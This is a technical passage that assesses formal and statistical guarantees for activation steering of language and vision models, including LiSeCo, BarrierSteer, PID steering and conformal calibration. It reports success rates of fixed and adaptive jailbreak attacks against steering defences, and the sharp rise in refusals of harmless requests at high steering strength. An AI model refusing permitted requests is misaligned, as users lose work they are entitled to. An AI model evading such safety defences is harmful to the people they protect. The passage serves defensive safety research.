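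The vision models in section 2 are much larger. ResNet-50 computes millions of ReLUs for every photograph, and CLIP's image encoder is a transformer, whose operations are harder to enclose between straight lines. None of these verification studies covers a network of that size or a language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models but expect it to keep scaling. Randomized smoothing works on larger networks but gives a statistical certificate (section 8).

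A developer can simplify verification by checking only the layers after the edit, over a declared set of activations. If the edit comes just before a final linear layer, the calculation is almost trivial, because steering shifts the margin by a fixed, exactly computable amount. But a late edit often comes after a misleading cue has spread through the network (section 2), so it may leave much of the cue's influence in place. An early edit, however, leaves most of the network to verify.

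## Do steering methods built on control theory give real guarantees?

Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a changing system, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor, in a desired state. Several recent methods apply it to activation steering, and each comes with a theorem. These theorems put bounds on the model's activations or on a learned classifier's output for those activations. None of them constrains the text the steered model generates, so the guarantees are conditional in the sense of section 1.

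A control engineer describes a system by its state, the numbers that capture its condition at one moment, and by a control input, the part the controller can choose. In a language model, the activation x serves as the state and the steering shift θ as the input:

xₜ₊₁ = ℓₜ₊₁(xₜ + θₜ),

where ℓₜ₊₁ is the next layer. An ordinary steering vector is an input that someone fixed in advance. A feedback controller measures the state and then chooses the input, so it can push hard on one activation and leave another alone.

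In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) use "control" only for interventions that enforce a constraint with a formal guarantee. They say that controlling a model's behaviour in this sense remains an open problem, and they aim instead to control its activations.

### LiSeCo and the smallest sufficient shift

LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control) uses a linear probe at each steered layer, trained to predict how an outside scorer, such as a toxicity classifier, will rate the text. The probe computes a score w·x from the activation x, and the user sets a limit c. LiSeCo leaves x unchanged unless the score exceeds c, in which case it adds the smallest shift that brings the score down to c.

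That shift has to satisfy w·θ = c − w·x. The dot product w·θ equals the length of w times the length of θ times the cosine of the angle between them, so a shift of a given length changes the score most when it points along w or directly against it. The shortest shift is therefore a multiple of w, and solving for the multiple gives

θ = ((c − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w.

If w = (3, 4) and the limit is 0, an activation of (1, 0.5) has a score of 3 + 2 = 5. The squared length of w is 25, so the shift θ is −5/25 times (3, 4), which is (−0.6, −0.8). Adding θ moves the activation to (0.4, −0.3), which has a score of 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

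Users can also state the limit as a probability p, which corresponds to a score of ln(p/(1 − p)). A limit of 50% is a score of 0, and a limit of 1% is a score of about −4.6. With the 1% limit, the shift in the example would be nearly twice as long.

ARGUS, the defence described in section 1, also computes the minimum strength needed to move an activation across a learned boundary. LiSeCo's theorem also shows that the shortest shift to the boundary is perpendicular to it. The theorem needs almost no assumptions, but like the proof about ablation in section 6, it holds even for a random direction, so it establishes little about the text the model generates.

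LiSeCo minimises the shift at each layer separately. Cheng and Amo Alonso would have preferred to minimise the shifts at all layers together, since each shift changes the activations that later layers receive, but that problem has no closed-form solution. The limit still holds at every steered layer, though the shifts may not be the smallest possible overall.

### When would the limit reach the output?

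Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that controlling the activation also controls the output if, for every possible activation, the probe's rating exactly matches the one the scorer would give after the rest of the model had run. They concede that this condition rarely holds. It would require all the remaining layers to act like a single linear map followed by a fixed curve. Their formula also passes the last layer's result straight to the scorer, although the scorer rates text, which depends on a series of sampled tokens.

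A weaker condition would be enough. If the probe were never wrong by more than η on any activation that steering produces, the user could lower the limit by η. But this error bound would have to be proven, and accuracy on held-out sentences does not prove it. The probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, just over 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for telling English from Spanish.

The ruler classifier of section 1 meets the exact condition, because its head is linear and can serve as its own probe. With a limit of 0, LiSeCo would guarantee the verdict "benign" for every photograph. The melanoma at (4, 2) would move to (3.5, 1.5), and its score would drop from 1 to 0. So a guarantee can cover the output and still be dangerous, which is the specification problem of section 6.

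The experiments used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. The steered activations always scored within the chosen range, as the theorem requires, so this result mainly confirms that the code works. Lower limits produced fewer toxic or negative texts in every model, but even the most extreme limits did not eliminate them. Steering from English to Spanish was almost completely successful on prompts like those used to train the probes. The average probability that the text was Spanish was 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma.

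On code prompts, the average fell to 0.93 for Mistral, 0.89 for Llama and 0.29 for Gemma. On other unfamiliar prompts, Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe their guarantees as holding in distribution, meaning on inputs like the training data, but the algebra holds for any activation, including Gemma's on code. Results worsened because the probe's score no longer reliably indicated the language of the text.

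That link can be weak even on familiar prompts. The researchers steered Llama in three ways, and the theorem applied equally to each. Steering only the last layer gave an average probability of Spanish of 0.40, even though hardly any computation follows that layer. Steering only a middle layer gave 0.78, and steering every layer from the eighth onwards gave 0.99.

### PID Steering and the average error

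Proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control is about a century old and common in industry. Its simplest part, proportional control, makes a correction proportional to the current error. A car with this type of cruise control needs extra throttle to climb a hill, but the controller supplies it only while the car is too slow, so the speed settles slightly below the target. Engineers call this gap the steady-state error.

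*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* shows that common difference-of-means methods, including plain addition and directional ablation, have the form of proportional controllers. The error at each layer is the difference in mean activation between the target prompts and the prompts being steered, and the steering vector is this error times a constant gain.

The paper's first proposition is that proportional steering is input-to-state stable for a suitable range of gains. This means the error stays within a bound that has two parts, one that shrinks from layer to layer and one that depends on the size of the disturbances. Disturbances here are any effects of the layers that the controller doesn't account for. If the disturbance settles at a constant value, the average error settles at a value proportional to it.

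A version with single numbers shows why. Suppose the error at the next layer is

e′ = e − Ke + d,

with a gain K of 0.5 and a constant disturbance d of 0.2. Starting from 1, the error goes to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and it approaches 0.4. At that point the correction is 0.2 per layer and exactly cancels the disturbance, so nothing changes any more.

PID Steering adds an integral term, which keeps a running sum of past errors. The sum grows until the error is gone and then supplies the constant push needed to offset the disturbance. In the example, with an integral gain of 0.1, the error falls slightly below zero after six layers and then settles at zero. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing and reduces this overshoot.

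The controller acts on the average error over the calibration prompts. If one prompt has an error of 3 and another has an error of −3, the average is zero and the controller makes no correction, although both activations are off target. The feedback also happens only during calibration, since the errors come from the two sets of training prompts. The method then applies the resulting vectors to a user's prompt without measuring whether they suit it. The stability result therefore doesn't address the variation between inputs described in section 3.

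The paper tests the theory on a randomly initialised 150-layer model and on the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It measures the dot product of the average error at each layer with the average error at the start. This dot product levelled off above zero under proportional steering and settled near zero with all three terms. But it is also zero when the remaining error is perpendicular to the initial error, so it can't show that the whole error has gone. Even an average error of zero would mean only that the activations of the steered prompts match those of the target prompts on average.

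### Control barrier functions

A stronger tool from control theory deals with one state at a time. A control barrier function b is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. Suppose the state h changes at the rate

ḣ = f(h) + g(h)u,

where f is the system's own motion, u is the control input and g describes how the input acts on the state. Then b is a control barrier function if, in every state, some input achieves

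ḃ ≥ −β(b(h)),

where ḃ is the rate at which b changes and β is a strictly increasing function with β(0) = 0. A common choice is β(b) = αb.

This works like a speed limit that tightens near the boundary. Suppose a robot cart must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. Let b be its distance from the wall minus 1 metre, and let α be 0.5 per second. At 4 metres from the wall, b is 3 and the cart may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. At 2 metres the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at 1 metre the cart may not approach at all. If the cart starts at least 1 metre away and obeys the limit, b stays at or above b(0)·e^(−αt) and so never becomes negative. If it starts closer than 1 metre, it has to back away.

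An engineer can write down b for the cart and measure it, but Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) have to learn it for a language model. Their method, BarrierSteer, described in *Barrier Steering*, trains small neural networks to give positive values to activations from safe answers and negative values to activations from unsafe ones. An automatic classifier labels each answer, and every token's activation gets the label of the whole answer. 320 harmful requests in nine sets of adversarial prompts yield about 2.75 million labelled activations. But the activation for a harmless opening word is labelled unsafe if the answer later becomes harmful.

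### The update and Theorem 1

BarrierSteer counts time in tokens and works at one layer. Let hₜ be the activation for the current token and hₜ₋₁ the one for the token before. The method treats the difference between them as the model's motion and assumes that it can choose the motion freely, so that ḣ = u. When a barrier is negative, it looks for the u closest to hₜ − hₜ₋₁ that satisfies

∇b·u + αb(hₜ) ≥ 0,

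where ∇b is the gradient, the direction in which b rises fastest. With a single barrier, the solution is the same kind of shortest shift as in LiSeCo. The steered activation is hₜ + λ∇b, with

λ = max(0, −αb(hₜ) − ∇b·(hₜ − hₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇b‖².

(This α sets how fast the activation has to return to safety. Unlike the steering strength in earlier sections, it doesn't multiply a fixed vector.)

To combine several barriers, Tran and colleagues use

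B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …),

a smooth function that never exceeds the lowest barrier. If B is at least zero, so is every barrier. Theorem 1 states that the update satisfies the condition above with B in place of b. An activation in the safe set then stays there, and for one outside it the violation V = −B shrinks:

V(h′) ≤ e^(−α)·V(h).

With α = 0.1, the violation falls by at least 9.5% per step, and with α = 0.01 by at least 1%. The theorem depends on two local assumptions:

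- The barriers and B have continuous derivatives.
- Over one step, the activation changes smoothly, and the difference between neighbouring tokens describes that change well.

The barrier networks satisfy the smoothness condition by design. The assumption about motion is harder to accept, because a language model computes a new activation for each token rather than moving the old one along a path. Tran and colleagues reply that they rely on the approximation for only one step at a time and that similar approximations have worked in other generative models, including diffusion models, which build an output by gradually removing noise. They do not bound the approximation's error.

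Suppose the barrier b is linear, with a value of −2 for the previous token and −5 for the current one, and α = 0.1. The step from the previous activation must raise b by at least 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the steered activation has b = −1.5. This corrects the current activation by 3.5, far more than 9.5% of 5. If b is instead −5 for the previous token and −4 for the current one, the model's own step already raises b by 1, more than the required 0.4, so the method leaves the activation unchanged. The promised shrinkage holds relative to the previous token in both cases, but in the second it fails relative to what the model would have computed without steering.

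This probably explains why tiny values of α work. On Qwen2-1.5B, α = 0.001 reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks from 23.9% to 0.2%, although a factor of e^(−0.001) is a reduction of only 0.1%. The update mainly stops the barrier value from dropping from one token to the next.

Combining many barriers can also mean that the theorem guarantees almost nothing. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues merged 14 barriers, one for each category of harm, with κ = 0.01. For B to reach zero, the 14 values must then average at least ln(14)/0.01, or about 264. Training gives no reward for raising a safe activation's value above zero, so few activations, if any, are likely to meet this condition. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to 0.9%, but more likely because the steering was very strong than because activations entered the safe set. Tran and colleagues reported only harmful answers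 for this experiment, so the effect on harmless requests is unknown.

### The theorem beside the results

Tran and colleagues tested four models on 80 harmful requests held out of training. The fixed attacks were of the same nine kinds as in the training data. The researchers also optimised an adaptive attack, used only for testing, against the model with its defence on.

On Gemma-2-9B, the average success rate of the fixed attacks fell from 19.5% to 0%, but the success rate under adaptive attack fell only from 70% to 53%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. On Llama2-7B, the success rate under adaptive attack fell from 72% to 1.6%. Theorem 1 applies equally to both models, so it can't explain this difference.

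Even the modest gain on Gemma may be due to chance. The paper gives α = 0.01 for its main results, but the figures for Gemma, Llama2 and a third model, Ministral-8B, match those it lists elsewhere for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, Gemma's adaptive rate was 73%, slightly above the rate without steering. Across seven values of α from 0.001 to 1, the adaptive rate ranged from 53% to 73% with no clear trend.

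Methods without a theorem sometimes resisted adaptive attacks as well as methods with one, or better. Adding safety reminders to Llama2's prompts lowered the attacks' success rate to 2%, but the model then refused 68% of harmless requests, compared with 43% under BarrierSteer. Directional ablation lowered the attacks' success rate on Gemma to 32%, but the model's score on school math problems fell from 74% to 50%.

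The control-theoretic update does seem to help. A further test on Gemma used the same learned barriers only to decide when to apply a fixed edit. The fixed attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time when the edit was vector addition and 12.5% when it was ablation, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer. The update is also fast, taking about 2.4 milliseconds per steered token.

The downside of a larger α is clearest on Qwen2-1.5B. All figures are percentages. The last two columns give accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

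| α | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 69.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

At α = 0.01, the adaptive rate falls by more than half and refusals hardly change. Lowering the rate to a few per cent makes the model refuse about 70% or more of harmless requests, so it loses most of its usefulness. An MMLU accuracy of 37.8% is also a heavy loss, since guessing would score 25%. The GSM8K score halves at the smallest α, but this is harder to interpret because plain addition, ablation and another constraint-based method also scored between 12% and 13%. The test set-up may be part of the cause.

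On Ministral-8B, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 raised refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 68% and lowered the mathematics score from 63% to 10%, though both figures varied widely between runs at the higher setting. In the theorem, the same change only makes the violation shrink faster, and the theorem does not limit the effect on harmless requests.

### From an activation to a robot's movement

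Tran and colleagues note that engineers have already built control barrier functions into neural networks, mainly for robots, and that most such methods assume a safety constraint known in advance, such as a limit on how close a cart can get to a wall. Steering the activations of a robot's model loses the advantage of a known constraint, because the constraint then applies to a learned quantity inside the network.

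Suppose a probe predicts how fast a robot arm is about to move, and LiSeCo keeps the prediction below 0.5 metres per second. If the probe can be wrong by 0.3, the model may still command 0.8. If the error were proven to be at most 0.3, the engineer could set the limit at 0.2 and guarantee that the commanded speed stays below 0.5. The arm's actual speed would also depend on delays, friction and its load, so guaranteeing that speed would require a model of the arm with bounds on those too. Section 9 discusses barriers that avoid the probe by acting on the motor commands and using measured distances.

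### The case for conditional guarantees

The researchers are mostly open about these limits. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer does not give a worst-case safety guarantee. Such a guarantee would need a barrier that matched the safety of the text for every prompt and answer. A finite set of examples can't establish that, and later layers can still turn a seemingly safe activation into unsafe text. They add that a single update may not bring the activation into the learned safe set.

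They argue that an approximate safe set is still useful. Classifiers that read activations already help detect unsafe behaviour in deployed systems, and steering uses the same signal to change the answer instead of only blocking it. Developers can also train a barrier for a newly discovered harm and add it without retraining the model. Cheng and Amo Alonso argue instead that, because LiSeCo fixes the probe's score exactly, how closely the text follows that score shows how much the model uses the direction the probe found.

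This helps developers find the cause of a failure, though it doesn't make failure less likely. If a LiSeCo model writes French when it should write Spanish, the developer knows that the shift was large enough by the probe's standard, and can look for the cause in the probe or the later layers. With an ordinary steering vector, the steering strength could also be the cause.

A conditional guarantee could also become part of a complete one. LiSeCo confines the activation to one side of a boundary. If the developer can also limit the activation's length, the two constraints define a bounded set, and the developer could use the tools in section 6 to try to prove that every activation in that set leads to an acceptable output. The proof would not depend on the probe being right, because it would cover the remaining layers directly. This seems feasible for a small image classifier, but the language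 models in these experiments are far too large for these tools.

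## What can testing and calibration guarantee statistically?

Statistical methods need only a system's answers on a sample of cases, so they work on networks far too large for the verification tools in section 6. However, they only bound how often the system fails, and most apply only to cases drawn the same way as the sample.

### The rule of three

The 1% bound in section 1, based on 300 photographs without a failure, follows from a general rule for independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

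By the same rule, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. The count would restart whenever the developer changed the steering vector or its strength. The 10⁻⁹ target applies to the aircraft's failure conditions (section 5), so a network may fail more often than that if other components catch its errors.

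The bound also assumes that the developer fixed the system before testing it. Suppose a developer tries ten strengths on the same 300 photographs and picks one that never failed. The 1% bound no longer holds, because any of the ten could have passed by chance. Dividing the 5% allowance for error equally among the ten strengths gives a valid bound of about 5.3/n, or 1.8%. Testing the chosen strength on 300 new photographs without a failure would restore the 1% bound. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on language models. It finds that the usable range of strengths has to be evaluated once the edit is fixed, because the range depends on the behaviour, direction, layer and model, and on how much lost capability the user will accept.

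### Conformal risk control

Plain testing evaluates a finished system, while conformal risk control uses data to set a threshold that guarantees a limit on the expected loss for the next case.

Suppose the steered skin classifier issues a verdict of "benign" by itself only when its score is below −λ, and otherwise refers the photograph to a doctor. A larger λ is more cautious. The developer proceeds as follows:

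1. Define a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. Here it is 1 if a melanoma gets an unreviewed "benign", and 0 otherwise.
2. Collect a calibration set of n photographs with known diagnoses, none of which helped to determine the steering vector or its strength.
3. Choose a limit ρ and find the smallest λ for which (sum of losses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ρ.

If no λ qualifies, the system refers everyone. With 999 photographs and a limit of 0.01, the system may miss up to nine melanomas in the calibration set at the chosen λ. A limit of 0.001 requires at least 999 photographs, because the formula gives 1/(n + 1) even with no losses. With 999 photographs, the system can't miss any melanomas, and allowing one miss would require 1,999.

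The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines cases as exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but photographs from one hospital followed by one from another generally do not.

Under this condition, the next patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. If the developer knew all n + 1 losses, they could choose the smallest λ that kept the average at or below ρ, and the next patient's expected loss would then be at most ρ. The developer doesn't know the last loss, so the formula counts it as 1, the worst possible value. The λ it selects is therefore at least as large as the one the developer would choose if they knew every loss. Since raising λ never increases a loss, the guarantee still holds.

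Conformal risk control limits the miss rate averaged over possible calibration sets as well as patients. After 999 photographs without a miss, it can support a limit of 0.1%, while the rule of three supports only 0.3%. The rule of three gives a higher limit because it provides 95% confidence about the particular system the hospital will use, which conformal risk control does not. An assessor would probably care more about the limit from the rule of three.

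The average also includes patients without melanoma. If 2% of patients have melanoma, a system that missed half of all melanomas would still satisfy a limit of 1%. The developer can avoid this by calibrating only on melanomas, but would then need 999 of them for a limit of 0.1%.

Calibration can make an inaccurate system meet a strict error limit only by withholding many of its answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers limits on the error rate among the answers a system gives. If the overall error rate μ exceeds the limit ρ, the system must withhold at least (μ − ρ)/(1 − ρ) of its answers, even if it can detect its errors perfectly. The steered CLIP model in section 2 misclassified 63.4% of the images in its worst-performing Waterbirds group. To keep the error rate among the answers it gives for that group below 10%, it would have to withhold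 at least 59% of its answers there.

### Why steering strength is different

The steering strength α can't be calibrated in the same way, because the argument above applies only when adjusting a parameter in one direction never makes any case less safe. α doesn't meet this condition, since increasing it can fix a fault that a weaker edit leaves in place, but increasing it too far damages the output.

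*Genesis Steering* (2026) measures Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behavior on 100 harmless prompts when it is steered towards refusing. The table below shows the results for one steering vector. The third column appears to give the share of degraded outputs. If a prompt counts as a failure when the model does not refuse or its output is degraded, the first two percentages imply that the overall failure rate is within the range in the last column.

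| Strength | Refused (%) | Degraded (%) | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 97 |
| 4 | 17 | 0 | 83 |
| 6 | 51 | 10 | 49–59 |
| 8 | 81 | 34 | 34–53 |
| 10 | 83 | 83 | 83–100 |
| 12 | 63 | 99 | 99–100 |

The standard rule can fail badly when the failure rate falls and then rises again as steering strength increases. As an extreme example, suppose a developer has 10,000 candidate strengths and ten calibration photographs, and each photograph gets the wrong verdict at a random half of the strengths. Any one strength has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten photographs right, so about ten strengths will do so by luck. For any of these, the formula gives a failure rate of (0 + 1)/11, or about 9%, but the actual rate on new photographs is 50%.

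### Guarantees without monotonicity

Real steering is less erratic than that, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows how to use this. Its guarantee depends on stability, meaning that adding or removing one calibration case hardly changes the loss at the selected setting. If the rule would keep the expected loss within a limit of ρ using all n + 1 cases, then using only n of them raises that limit by at most a stability allowance. This allowance is zero in the standard, monotonic case.

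His most general result covers any loss between 0 and 1 and any fixed list of settings that includes one with zero loss on every case. No steering strength is likely to achieve that, but a developer could meet the condition by ending the list with "refer every patient to a doctor". The allowance is large and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. For ten strengths plus referral, the formula gives an allowance of 6.7 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases and 0.25 points with a million. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take nearly seven million cases.

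The allowance is much smaller when the loss varies smoothly with the setting. If one unit of strength changes any case's loss by at most 2, and the average loss is falling by at least 0.5 per unit where it crosses ρ, the allowance is 4/(n + 1), or 0.4 points with 999 cases. This version still works when the average loss follows a U-shaped curve, because it uses the lowest strength at which the average loss reaches ρ. However, a yes-or-no verdict changes abruptly with strength, so the developer would have to use a smoother loss, such as the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer.

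In Angelopoulos's experiments, none of which involved steering, the allowances were small. He estimated 0.6 percentage points for an ImageNet classifier that could decline to answer, calibrated on 1,000 images, and about 0.007 points for a program that outlines polyps. He made these estimates by resampling the calibration data and leaves it to future work to prove that such estimates are reliable, so a developer who relied on one would have strong evidence but not a complete proof.

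Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, obtained a related guarantee at about the same time. Their procedure starts at the safe end of the range and moves towards more aggressive settings only while the corrected average loss stays within the limit. It too assumes smooth losses and a form of stability. They also apply the idea to two complete policies, one known to be safe and one optimised for performance. The calibrated system takes answers from the optimised policy but rejects some that the safe policy would have been much less likely to give. An unsteered language model could serve as the safe policy and its steered version as the optimised one, since both assign a probability to every answer. But this only makes sense if the unsteered model is already safe, and developers often steer a model because it is unsafe.

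For a short list of strengths, an older procedure called Learn-then-Test seems more practical. The developer puts the strengths in a fixed order before seeing the calibration results, then tests each in turn for evidence that its failure rate is below ρ. The procedure stops at the first strength that fails this test, and the developer may use any of the earlier ones. The guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%, and needs no assumption about how the loss varies with strength. At 95% confidence, 299 photographs with no failures are enough for a limit of 1%, however many strengths pass. But if the first strength on the list is too weak, the procedure stops immediately and certifies nothing.

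### Filtering tokens and flagging sentences

Researchers have applied conformal methods to systems that change or check a language model's output, though these systems do not edit activations.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, filter the tokens that a model may choose. Before each token, a classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues from that token. The method blocks tokens for which this probability is below a threshold c. If the probabilities were exact, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbed would be at most

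c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p,

where p is the probability that the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over prompts that led to safe answers. If p is 95% for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 5.3% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.8 at most 21%.

A trained classifier's estimates are not exact, so Einbinder and colleagues set c by conformal risk control on a held-out set of safe answers. This works because lowering c can only make the filter intervene less. The resulting guarantee is closer to one of specificity than of safety, because it limits unnecessary interventions but not how many harmful answers get through.

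*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds warnings to medical summaries written by a language model. One part of the system flags summary sentences that the source does not support, and aims to limit the share of summaries that contain an unsupported sentence without a flag. With the limit set at 15%, this share was 5.7% to 12.8% on held-out documents across five collections, and the system flagged 8% to 24% of the sentences. Another part uses Learn-then-Test to point out important source sentences that the summary omits. It also met a 15% limit, but on the three collections with the longest documents it marked 62% to 72% of the source text for doctors to review.

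These limits apply to errors as labelled by another language model, GPT-5. On 46 documents that clinicians also annotated, the system flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences the clinicians found. Bedi and colleagues suggest a hospital could calibrate on its own clinicians' labels instead.

They also warn against calibrating one threshold and then adding a second without recalibrating. Their system flags a source sentence only if it looks both important and missing, so adding a second test can make the system miss omissions that the first alone would have caught. The same mistake is easy to make with conditional steering. If the developer calibrates a referral threshold with the edit always on and later adds a ruler detector, the old guarantee no longer applies.

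### Calibrating activation steering itself

No published method appears to calibrate activation steering with a finite-sample limit on how often the steered model fails. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe current practice as ad hoc tuning of the steering strength. More systematic rules exist, but they control quantities other than the failure rate.

*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers language-model agents, chooses the largest strength that keeps the steered next-token probabilities close to the unsteered ones, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below a threshold ε. A standard inequality then limits the change in the probability of any set of next tokens to √(ε/2), which is 0.1 if ε is 0.02. But the limit grows with the length of the answer, to √(Tε/2) for T tokens if the rule holds at every token. With the same ε, it reaches 1 at 100 tokens and is then uninformative, because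 no probability can change by more than 1. Limiting change also does not limit error, because the unsteered answer may be wrong.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) sets the steering strength from the quartiles of scores for harmful and harmless prompts, and uses a calibrated classifier to decide whether to add or remove the refusal direction. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens steering on prompts unlike its reference data, and turns it off when a prompt fits the data worse than every reference prompt did. If the reference scores came from n held-out prompts, and a new prompt were exchangeable with them, the chance that it would turn steering off would be at most 1 in n + 1. This bound would not limit how often the steered model is wrong.

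The closest work, *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), steers a robot by rewording the instructions given to its vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. A predictor estimates whether rewording would improve on the original instructions, and the system rewords them only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The researchers calibrate the threshold on cases where rewording made the robot perform worse. They prove that, for such cases, the chance of rewording stays below a chosen limit.

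The method would transfer to activation steering fairly directly. A developer would run each calibration case with and without the edit, record which edits did harm, and choose a threshold for the gate. Raising the threshold only makes the system steer less often, so the standard monotonic rule applies. This makes it easier to calibrate whether to steer than how strongly to steer. The calibrated threshold would limit the harm that steering adds, but it would not cover the unsteered model's faults, which remain whenever the gate stays closed.

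### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about a particular input. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the most common answer has a probability p above one half, no change to the image shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

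can alter the majority answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The result holds because a small change to the image hardly changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the shares of the vote cannot change much either.

The true p is unknown, so the system has to estimate a lower bound on it from a sample. If all n copies get the same answer, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With σ = 0.5, this bound gives a radius of 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.60 for 10,000. Earlier work typically used tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per image, which is very slow on a large model.

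*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers written prompts about images. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so a second language model labelled each one "harmful" or "harmless", and the vote was between these two labels. For a robot with a fixed list of commands, the commands can serve as the labels. Using 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 gave. Those 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer and 38 seconds for 1,000 copies. Some prompts received no certificate because the model's answers were mostly harmful.

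The guarantee depends on the model that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid if this model is wrong less than half the time, but the proof assumes that it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. A model that mislabels 40% of harmful answers and no harmless ones violates this assumption. If 70% of the answers are harmful, it will label 58% of all answers as harmless, and the system will certify the wrong majority.

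The certified changes are also small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. A radius of 1.23 spread evenly over them allows each to change by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step of 8-bit brightness. Adding a ruler that covered 5% of the picture and changed the pixels there by 0.5 would produce a change of length 43, compared with the certified 1.23.

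The experiments added noise to the image but not to the prompt. Text has no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise, but one can replace tokens at random. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues did this for a safety detector built on GPT-4o and certified it against changes to about two tokens on average.

### Smoothing a steered model

These experiments used LLaVA without steering, so the following claims about a steered model are inferred from the theorem. The theorem treats the classifier as a black box, so it would cover the steering vector, any gate and any autoencoder along with the network. It would guarantee that the steered system's majority verdict stays the same for every image within the radius, though that verdict could still be wrong for all of them. The guarantee would not cover specificity or the ruler, which changes the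 image by more than the radius.

Noise could also stop the steering from working. A vector computed from clean photographs may not fit the activations of noisy ones, and a ruler detector may miss a ruler in a noisy photograph. The developer should therefore use noisy photographs too when computing the vector and training the detector.

A developer could instead add the noise to the activation just after the edit. This would certify that the verdict is the same for all activations within some radius, which would cover errors in the steering vector. In section 1, an error of length 0.1 in the vector moved the activation by 0.5 at a strength of −5. With σ = 0.5, the radius reaches 0.5 if the majority verdict has a probability of at least 84%. The developer would still need a limit on the size of the error in the vector.

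Noise could also be added to the steering strength α alone. If the supplier in section 5 wants to change the strength from −5 to −4, noise with σ = 1 and a majority of at least 84% would certify that a given patient's verdict stays the same. But the certificate would apply to a system that votes over many strengths, not to the device the hospital bought.

### When the population changes

Testing a steered classifier on 3,000 of one hospital's photographs without a failure does not establish its failure rate at another hospital, because the trials did not sample that hospital's patients. The change of hospital also invalidates the guarantee from conformal risk control, which requires calibration and deployment data to be exchangeable. An attacker who chooses inputs after studying the system breaks exchangeability too.

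Kotte tested this by calibrating language models on one data set and using them on another where their error rate exceeded the limit. With a fixed threshold, the system exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not prevent this, although it helped when the data changed gradually. A stricter monitor correctly certified none of the 16, but it had to be given the correct answer to every case it judged. Hospitals often learn a diagnosis only weeks later, and may never learn it for patients they send home.

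Smoothing is partly an exception because the system generates its own noise, so a radius computed for a new photograph is valid even if the photograph comes from an unfamiliar camera. But any average radius or accuracy measured on the old photographs may no longer hold, and the same is true of the measured error rate of a model that sorts the answers.

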